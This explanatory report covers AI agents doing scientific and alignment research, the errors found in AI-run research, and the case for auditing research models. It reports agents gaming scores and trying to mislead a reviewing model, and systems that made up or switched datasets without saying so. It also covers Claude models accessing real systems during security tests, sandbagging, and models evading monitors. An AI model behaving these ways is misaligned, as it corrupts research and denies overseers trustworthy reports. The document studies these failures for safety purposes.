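The time limit also matters. In a separate check, the developers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce their methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on only 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it had fully matched or beaten the result on 33. The developers attribute the remaining failures in this check to limited computing resources and the agent's ability. An agent may therefore think of a good method but still score low on NatureBench because it lacks the time or skill to carry it out.

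The developers also examined how ten of the models succeeded and failed. In 45.5% of successful runs, the agent turned the scientific problem into a standard prediction task and trained a model on labelled examples. Only 8.3% of successes came from an alternative method based on reasoning about the science. Choosing the wrong method was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 45.1% of failures. The developers conclude that agents succeed mainly by recasting problems in familiar forms and seldom by inventing new science. That seems right, though finding that a standard method works as well as a specialised one can be a useful discovery, especially if the standard method takes fewer resources.

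### Agents that reduce alignment failures

Agents can also do research on AI safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether they could find training methods that make models behave better. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy)
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
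- following instructions hidden in documents or tool output
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. They started from a shared literature review, then proposed methods, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time. They could read one another's results and continue for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another model checked their code before each run.

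Each failure had three to five tests. The score for a test is the share of the possible improvement that the new training achieves:

c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If training raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, c is 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of these values:

C = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Values of 0.8 and 0.2 give an overall score of 0.4, and the overall score is zero if any test shows no improvement. This scoring rewards methods that work on every test. A method also failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

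For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in almost all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds longer conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. Using several tests was important because methods developed on only one did not generalise.

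### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, in an average of 6.4 hours.

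The humans had one attempt, while the agents could learn from their results and try again. This made the check on general abilities especially hard for the humans, who couldn't adjust a method that failed it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero.

The agents also had many more chances. Their best result came from roughly 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Suppose that human and AI ideas were equally good and their scores varied independently. The best of the 154 would still be an AI idea with probability

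150 / 154 ≈ 97%

and the agents would win on all seven failures about 83% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's. Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They treat it as evidence that agents can find promising methods at a scale people cannot match, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid each researcher.

In another experiment, 30 runs started from the human ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. When agents can test so many methods, the starting idea may not matter much.

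The team also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours the trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. A score of 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent had been using Petri scores to improve its data, so the audit was not an independent test. Anthropic's full training also has to cover far more than these ten failures.

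Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts produced a method that the paper reports as a success, but the 39 cases include only the cheating that the team's monitor detected.

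### From measurable failures to vague questions

The agents succeeded under unusually good conditions. People had already identified the failures and built tests for them, each attempt took about half an hour, and hidden tests could expose methods that only seemed to work. A question such as whether a model would stay honest after years of independent work has none of these advantages. Researchers would first have to decide what evidence could answer it, and they might disagree.

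The TASTE results suggest that language models are not yet good at this kind of judgement. An agent working on a vague question would have to make many such judgements without a score to check them against.

Searching through many ideas can make an unreliable score more misleading. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and random error typically shifts each score by two points. The highest score will be about five points too high on average. A hidden test can reveal this luck, but it can't correct an error that both tests share, such as a judge that always scores confident writing as honest, because a method that exploits the error will do well on both.

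*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Alignment research includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise, so its results could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that their next model was safe when it was not, whereas if the research had found no solution, they would know that they had a problem.

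This is a reason to be cautious about what agents' success on benchmarks implies, but vague problems can become measurable. Sycophancy was once only a general complaint about chatbots, and researchers can now test for it. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, which agents could then use to develop a remedy. Somebody would still have to notice the behaviour and recognise it as a failure.

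## Errors in AI-run research and how to find them

A language model can write an equally confident account of an experiment that worked, one that crashed and one that never ran. A reader with only the finished paper may be unable to tell which of these happened. Most errors are easier to find in the code, the data files or the execution log, which records everything the system did, including failed runs.

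| Error | What goes wrong | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented method or result | The paper describes a step that never happened or a number that no run produced | The log contains no matching run |
| Data leakage | Information about the test answers reaches the method under test | The code that divides the data, or a score that is too good to be possible |
| Flattering benchmark | The test is easier, or the rival method weaker, than the claim implies | The datasets and rival methods that the system could have used |
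| Misused metric | The score does not measure what the study set out to improve | The original instructions, compared with the paper |
| Post-hoc selection | The paper reports only the analyses that came out well | The number of analyses in the log, compared with the number in the paper |
| Overstated conclusion | The claim covers more than the data do | The paper itself |

### Invented methods and results

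Fabrication can begin with an experiment that the system can't finish. *Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 runs in which agents tried to reproduce scientific experiments, and found that 17 departed from the method. In 16 of those, the agent left the experiment incomplete, largely because it ran out of memory or time. An agent short of memory might also shrink the training data and remove part of the neural network to make the program run. The study calls all of these departures "methodological hallucinations", which is a broad use of the term. Cutting an experiment short is reasonable when memory or time is limited, as long as the agent doesn't report having run the full experiment.

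The data can be invented too. *YouRA* (2026) compares 30 papers from a research system of that name with 30 from each of two others. Two separate analyses agreed that 27 of YouRA's papers used real data, compared with 17 of AI-Scientist-v2's and 11 of MLR-Agent's. Artificial data are legitimate in many studies, but readers need to know when they are used.

Google addressed this problem when it extended Co-Scientist to write whole papers. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the extended system has a scoring rule that penalises fabrication and plagiarism, and a module that compares the numerical claims in a draft with the code's logs and removes any that don't match. To test these safeguards, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google had 30 experts write 450 blind reviews of 150 AI-written papers. The main measure, the share of papers with a fabricated main result, was 4% with the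 safeguards, 46% for the same system without them and 90% for a comparison system.

This is a large improvement over the version without safeguards, which is the right baseline. But that version lacked both safeguards, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from checking drafts against logs. The 4% is also imprecise, because if each system wrote 50 of the papers, it represents only two, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Schmidgall named two remaining problems, selective reporting and descriptions of methods that don't match the code. A module that checks numbers would miss both, because every number in such a paper can be real.

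### Data leakage and switched datasets

*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, by Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, reports the most careful tests of the other errors. The team tested two open systems, Agent Laboratory and AI-Scientist-v2, on a task invented to prevent the underlying models from recalling published answers. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether the answer is "accept" or "reject". The systems had to develop a program that predicts the answer.

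To test for leakage, the team secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. A program that had worked out the rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of them, so a much higher score would mean that the program had seen the test answers or that the system had changed the test.

Neither system trained on the test answers, but AI-Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. The code showed that it had often used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of these runs, according to its log, it made up data to speed up training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, below the 70% limit, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion.

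### Flattering benchmarks and misused metrics

Luo and colleagues next offered the systems 20 datasets, ranging from very easy to very hard, and asked them to choose four. The datasets were named with random codes, but the systems could see the best existing score on each one, which was higher for easier datasets. AI-Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets. When the researchers hid the existing scores, this fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

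Easy datasets make a method's accuracy look high, but they also leave less room to improve on the best existing score. AI-Scientist-v2's preference for easy datasets is therefore not clear evidence that it was trying to make its own method look good. The preference still produces a poor test, since success on easy data is weak evidence that a method will work on hard data.

Comparing a method only with weak alternatives can make it look better than it is, just as much as testing it on an easy dataset can. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, report an AI-run study that avoided this error. Agents running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash developed a method for forecasting sea-surface temperatures. Before testing it, they set a rule that it had to beat three simple forecasts. One assumes that present conditions will continue, another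 uses the historical average, and the third assumes that the present departure from the average will gradually fade. The table gives the typical error of each, so lower is better.

| Months ahead | Agents' method | Present conditions continue | Historical average | Departure fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.251 | 0.773 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 0.562 | 0.773 | 0.508 |
| 6 | 0.796 | 0.907 | 0.773 | 0.766 |
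| 12 | 0.923 | 1.154 | 0.773 | 0.879 |

The agents' method beats at least one rival in every row. Another paper could have compared it only with the historical average for short forecasts and only with present conditions for long ones, and every number would have been correct. The third rival beats the agents' method at all four forecast distances, and this paper reports the hypothesis as refuted.

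A metric can mislead even when the comparison is fair. Co-Scientist designed a medical question-answering system that beat six leading models on a health benchmark. Three doctors then compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. TechFeed reports that the new system was significantly better in only one of nine categories, a lower risk of harmful answers. That could matter a great deal to patients, but the benchmark result suggested a much broader improvement. The automatic grader's scores also correlated poorly with the doctors' judgements.

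Luo and colleagues tested for deliberate misuse of metrics by defining two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to examples with many shapes and the other to examples with many colours. They then introduced errors that lowered one measure more than the other, so a system trying to make its results look good would report whichever was higher. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. AI-Scientist-v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs, using its own measures instead. The reporting was careless, but there is no sign that either system chose measures to make its results look better.

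### Post-hoc selection

Post-hoc selection means running many analyses and reporting only those that came out well. Suppose an agent tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of a positive result. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The agent could then write a paper about the one positive result, with a p-value below 0.05 and code that reproduces it. Nothing in that paper would be false, but readers would need to know about the other 19 tests to interpret the result. One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. A p-value of 0.03 would then no longer count as significant for the best of 20 tests, though it would for a single planned test.

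Analyses of the same dataset are rarely independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of a false positive is below 64%, though usually still above 5%. Dividing the threshold is then stricter than necessary, so some true effects will fail the test.

In machine learning, this error usually means choosing among versions of a program by their scores on the test data. Researchers are supposed to choose with separate validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues checked whether the two systems followed this rule. They took five versions of each experiment, ranked from best to worst on all the data, and reversed the test scores but left the other scores unchanged. A system that chose by validation scores would pick the same version as before.

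| System | Picks the version with the best validation score, before and after reversal | Picks the version with the worst validation score, before and after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% → 43.5% | 1% → 10% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 82% → 31.5% | 0% → 49% |

Test scores influenced which version both systems chose, heavily so in AI-Scientist-v2, so the reported score of the chosen version tends to be too high. This happens partly because the programs around the models include the test scores in the information used to choose. Withholding those scores until a version has been chosen would remove the problem and take little effort.

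*OmniScientist* (2026) describes an automatic guard against a related error, in which a system whose study has failed presents a side result as the main finding. Its program requires the headline finding to come from one of the study's primary tests and moves unsupported analyses from the findings to the log. This works only if the system chose its primary tests before it saw the results.

### Overstated conclusions and missing failures

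A study can avoid all of these errors and still end with a claim that is too broad. It might report an effect in one cell line as an effect in patients, or a correlation as a cause. This is the easiest error to spot from the paper alone, because the paper contains both the data and the claim. It is also common in models' writing. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which language models' summaries of research overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to broaden a claim.

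Chauhan's main concern is that the papers these systems read already overrepresent positive results. In one set of social science experiments, studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found no effect. This amounts to post-hoc selection by a whole field, which can happen even if each laboratory runs a single honest test.

To measure the distortion, Chauhan defines the null result gap:

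Δ = P(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − P(the hypothesis is true)

Both probabilities refer to published hypotheses. In psychology, a project that repeated 100 studies confirmed about 36% of them. If 92% of hypotheses in the literature are presented as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The estimated gaps are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. These figures are rough, as Chauhan acknowledges. A failed repetition doesn't prove a hypothesis false, and the fields were chosen because their problems are unusually well documented.

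An AI scientist can widen the gap at three points. First, its literature search tends to find papers that support the hypothesis, partly because authors often leave negative findings out of their abstracts. Second, it turns mixed evidence into a tidy story. Third, a model acting as judge may prefer the confident version, which then becomes the starting point for the next round of ideas. Chauhan gives these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together make the distortion 2.18 times as large. The multipliers are guesses based on studies of related tools, and nobody has measured them in an AI scientist. Applied to psychology, they give a distortion of 1.22, but two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Chauhan therefore treats the result as an index, but it adds little to the argument, which is plausible without it.

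One of Chauhan's examples is "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use. Many early experiments supported it, but a large 2016 study across several laboratories found little sign of the effect. A system that retrieves only the earlier papers could recommend treatments based on the effect. In this case, a search for failed replications would solve the problem, and the log would show whether the system had made one. A search can't find unpublished experiments, so Chauhan also proposes databases of negative results.

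### What reviewers miss without the log

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the code and logs help a reviewer. For each of four errors, they collected 200 projects by the two systems, 100 with the error and 100 without it. The reviewer was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for. It judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

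| Error | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Errors caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the reviewer did barely better than guessing. The result for data leakage is partly due to the study's design. The systems had not leaked data themselves, so the team planted the error by editing the code and logs, and such an edit need not leave any sign in the paper. The gains for benchmarks and post-hoc selection are better evidence because the systems made those errors themselves.

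The reviewer's false alarms are a bigger problem in practice than one would expect from its accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects involve post-hoc selection. With the logs and code, the reviewer would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 others, so only 22% of its warnings would be correct. With the paper alone, only 12% would be correct, barely above the 10% expected from picking projects at random. A warning from such a reviewer is a good reason for a person to check the log, but it is much too weak to justify rejecting a paper.

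An earlier test of models as proofreaders had even worse results. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, no model found more than 21.1% of the known errors in a set of manuscripts, and at most 6.1% of the errors any model reported were known ones. Current models are probably much better than those 2025 models at noticing errors visible in the text, but even a stronger model can't find 19 unreported tests by reading a paper that doesn't mention them.

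People confirmed 203 of the 270 warnings (75%) from the automatic checker in *YouRA*. Its warnings were most often correct for invented methods (90%) and least often for nonexistent references (52%). These figures don't measure how many errors the checker missed.

### Checks in order of cost

A reader with the paper, code and log can start with checks that take minutes and stop as soon as one undermines the main claim.

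1. Look up the references and compare the main claim with the data described in the paper. Software can help with the references. Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, introduce a Citation Checker for this purpose. Because about half of the "nonexistent" references in the *YouRA* test turned out to exist, a person should search for a missing reference before accusing anyone of inventing it.

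2. Match the paper with the files. Every important number should appear in a result file, and every dataset named in the paper should be one that the code opened. The check in *OmniScientist* does this automatically, using the log as the standard instead of the agent's own account. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, offer another automatic audit of AI-written papers.

3. Count the analyses. The log should show how many hypotheses, datasets, metrics and versions the system tried, and whether it set its criteria before seeing the results. If the paper reports one test out of 20, the p-value needs correcting. A log that begins with the successful run is incomplete, and the reader should ask for the rest.

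4. Have a specialist read the parts of the code that divide the data, calculate the score and run the rival methods. In *Mechanist* (2026), experts and model judges rated how well three systems tested claims from 16 papers. Both groups ranked the same system first, but the experts saw larger differences, perhaps because they noticed subtler errors in the methods. They gave the best system 92% for running experiments and 83% for designing them, so the design deserves more of the specialist's time.

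5. Rerun the main result from a clean copy of the code, with different random numbers. This often fails for dull reasons. *PaperDoctor* (2026) had agents try to reproduce results from 40 papers, some of them AI-written. For 47% of the planned reproductions, the agents never ran a command, most often because the authors' files didn't explain how. Of those that did run, 34.5% ended in an error or a different number and another 27% produced a warning. An AI scientist can save its exact commands and settings as it works, so it has less excuse than a person for leaving them out.

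6. Test the claim on new data or in a new experiment. This costs the most, and it is the only check on the list that can expose a false finding when the system did everything correctly. It should wait until the cheaper checks are complete, because a laboratory could otherwise spend months testing a programming error.

### Honest mistakes and questionable conduct

The same error can be accidental in one project and deceptive in another. An ordinary bug may cause a program to mix training and test data. Agent Laboratory's tendency to choose the first datasets on a list is poor judgement. Post-hoc selection may happen because a program gives the model test scores it should not have, and a model may overstate a conclusion because the papers it learned from have that tone. Fixing these errors requires better code or instructions, and the results still need to be corrected.

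An error raises a question of conduct when the log contains information that contradicts the paper. If an experiment crashed and the agent received the error message, but the paper gives a result anyway, the model wrote something that its own input contradicted. The same applies when an agent makes up a dataset and describes it as the one the user supplied. Breaking an explicit rule is also more serious than making a bad choice that no rule covered.

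The log may contain an error message that the agent writing the paper never saw, because a long project can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. Investigators should first check what was in that agent's input. They can then repeat the task with the message clearly visible and see whether the agent makes the same false claim.

Auditors can also change which answer would make the system look good, as Luo and colleagues did with their two metrics. An error that follows the order of a list is probably a bad habit, but one that keeps favouring whichever answer makes the system look good is much more worrying and would justify testing the same model for dishonesty in other kinds of work.

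## Why research ability raises the stakes of behavioural auditing

A model that sometimes misreports experiments does more damage if it runs thousands of them than if it runs ten. The case for auditing research models more closely builds on this point with four premises: models do a growing share of research, people check a smaller fraction of what the models produce, some results shape later models or the judgement of whether those models are safe, and some experiments could cause harm while running. If these premises hold, more depends on the model's honesty (whether its reports match what it did) and its restraint (whether it stays within the limits people set).

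The argument doesn't assume that models are becoming less honest. Suppose a model runs 100 experiments a week and misreports 1% of them, and people have time to check 50, catching every false report they check. The average number that slip through each week is

100 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

If the model runs 1,000 experiments and people can still check only 50, the number becomes

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.05) = 9.5

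Suppose a model runs 100 experiments and misreports 1% of them. Reviewers have time to check 50, chosen at random, and they catch every misreported result they check. On average, 0.5 false results go unnoticed. If the model runs 1,000 experiments and reviewers can still check only 50, the average rises to 9.5, which is 19 times as many. To bring it back to 0.5, the model would have to misreport only about one experiment in 1,900.

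### How much research models do

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let the AI evaluation non-profit METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

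The main measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

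Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and needs companies' cooperation for future assessments. The public data are also ambiguous. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Only the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

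Anthropic's own account changed during these months. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

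On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the gain must plausibly come from AI automating research. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement.

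Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in November The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* quoted the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

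An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind. Both accounts could also be true. If experiments have to wait for computing time, AI can take over much of the researchers' work without making the whole process faster. The first premise therefore doesn't depend on acceleration, since a company could progress at last year's speed with models doing twice as much of the work.

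AI systems' research ability is still limited. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". In biology, people still carry out most of the physical experiments that AI systems propose.

### How much people still check

According to Google DeepMind's figures, a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which leaves some room for human oversight. But a person can steer a task without reading the result, and AI made the other 12% of changes without human steering or contributions.

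Cotra's analysis suggests how thinly Anthropic's researchers may have to spread their attention. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", meaning better methods that achieve more with the same compute. If compute supplied a share s of earlier growth and continues to grow at the old rate, doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve x times as fast, where

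s + (1 − s)x = 2

If s is between a third and a half, x is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing time for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, that work has to increase by x squared, or 4 to 9 times. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's final guess is an increase of about 10 times.

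Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times, but this is weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR warned that researchers rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

If output rose tenfold while people spent the same number of hours checking it, each result would get a tenth as much attention. AI can speed up the checking too, but people would then be relying on one model's account of another model's work.

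When Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, it searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what the models did (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 750 working years.

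These transcripts came largely from tests and training, so the numbers don't measure the share of research results that people check. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has published that share. It has probably fallen, because output has grown much faster than the number of people, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Research that affects the next model

While a false result about a drug will probably come to light when another laboratory tests the drug, a false result about a training method can go straight into the next model, which may then help to evaluate the one after that. This already happens on a small scale. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one Claude model wrote training data for an early version of another.

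Models also contribute to the evidence that they are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, includes Claude's review of part of the assessment. The search for further security incidents depended on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models. If Claude tended to excuse some kind of misconduct, the search could miss it, and Anthropic would conclude that it was rare.

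A biased review by Claude would weaken only one of several checks, because Anthropic's staff wrote the assessment and METR reviewed it separately. This premise is therefore true today but less alarming than it would be if models made the final decision. It will matter more if companies start to treat agreement between models as a substitute for outside review.

### Experiments that can cause harm

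Most research by AI systems has little potential to hurt anyone. An agent that trains a small model or analyses old survey data may waste money or mislead readers, but people can correct the result later. The security tests were different because running them caused the harm. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

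The people who set up the tests caused the error, and an agent that believes it is attacking a simulated company is following its instructions. The incidents are therefore better evidence that experiments can cause harm than that Claude intended any. They also show why restraint matters in a research model, because when the barrier around an experiment fails, the only protection left may be the model stopping when it sees signs that the target is real.

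In biology, a different concern is that a model might help someone who intends harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI help makes beginners more capable in a real laboratory. Their randomised trial, the largest public one of its kind, had 153 participants. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they learned who had received AI help, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Help from models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

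This is good evidence against the claim that models with high benchmark scores quickly turn beginners into competent biologists, but the trial could have missed a moderate effect. If 10% of people without AI would finish the tasks, AI help would have to raise that to about 27% for a trial with 153 people in two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial also provides little evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

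Anthropic has become more cautious about its newer models. In September, its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as reaching the lower of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had seen concerning results in its own trials and had blocked possible attempts at misuse.

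Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its risk rating for existing types of weapon after discovering an eleven-month gap in this screening. During such a gap, protection depends more on the model's own refusals, which is a reason to audit them with the screening switched off.

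### Low risk because of limited ability

In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from the company's models as of July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to training meant to make the models behave well.

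METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR had no independent measurements to test the claim. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

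In May, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and relied mainly on other evidence showing that the model couldn't do research in the key fields without people. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the danger from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

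Research ability helps a model avoid detection more directly than most skills do. To sabotage an experiment without specialists noticing, a model has to know which flaw would change the result and which checks the specialists will run. A model that can barely finish an experiment is unlikely to manage this, but one that can design good controls can also design a control that looks sound but misses the flaw. Hiding misconduct from a monitor is also easier for a model that can predict what the monitor looks for.

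It is also becoming harder to show that models' research ability is still limited. Models now score so highly on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks that the tests no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

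Although none of this shows that current models are dangerous, it means that developers will eventually, perhaps soon, be unable to argue that a model is safe because it can't cause harm. They will then need evidence that the model wouldn't cause harm or that safeguards would stop it. Behavioural audits are one of the few ways to get evidence about what a model would do.

### Checking the results instead

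If a proof passes a proof assistant or a drug works in a well-controlled trial, it doesn't matter whether the model that proposed it is honest. Critics of behavioural auditing can reasonably say that science has always judged claims by evidence, not by the character of the person making them. Money for studying a model's conduct might do more good if spent on replications.

Direct checks are also powerful even when people can't check everything. If a laboratory checks a random 5% of results, the chance of catching at least one of k false ones is

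1 − 0.95^k

Spot checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 false results, but only a 14% chance if there are three. A model that fabricates often will therefore probably be caught without any audit of its conduct, but spot checks are much less useful against rare misconduct with serious consequences.

The objection holds when someone can check a result completely before anyone relies on it. Much of mathematics meets that standard, and so do predictions that researchers can test on data the model has never seen. A laboratory should put replication first for such work.

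Checking a model's results fails when the problem is something the model didn't do. Anthropic's risk report discusses "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model asked to look for flaws in a safety method could report three real but minor flaws and omit a serious one. Every statement in its report would be true, so checking each one would not reveal the omission. Checking results afterwards also cannot undo harm that occurred during the experiment, as in the security tests.

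### People also err and cheat

Some human scientists fabricate data, leave out failed experiments and overstate conclusions, yet universities don't test scientists' honesty thousands of times before letting them into a laboratory. Science relies on supervision, replication and penalties for fraud to deal with misconduct. Keeping a useful AI system out of a laboratory for an error rate that the laboratory accepts from its staff would be unfair and possibly harmful. An AI scientist can also keep a complete log and repeat the same task, which makes some of its misconduct easier to investigate than a person's.

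This argument is right that an audit should compare a model with people doing the same work under the same pressure. Most studies of AI errors have no such comparison. If the model behaves better, replacing it with a person would make the research less reliable.

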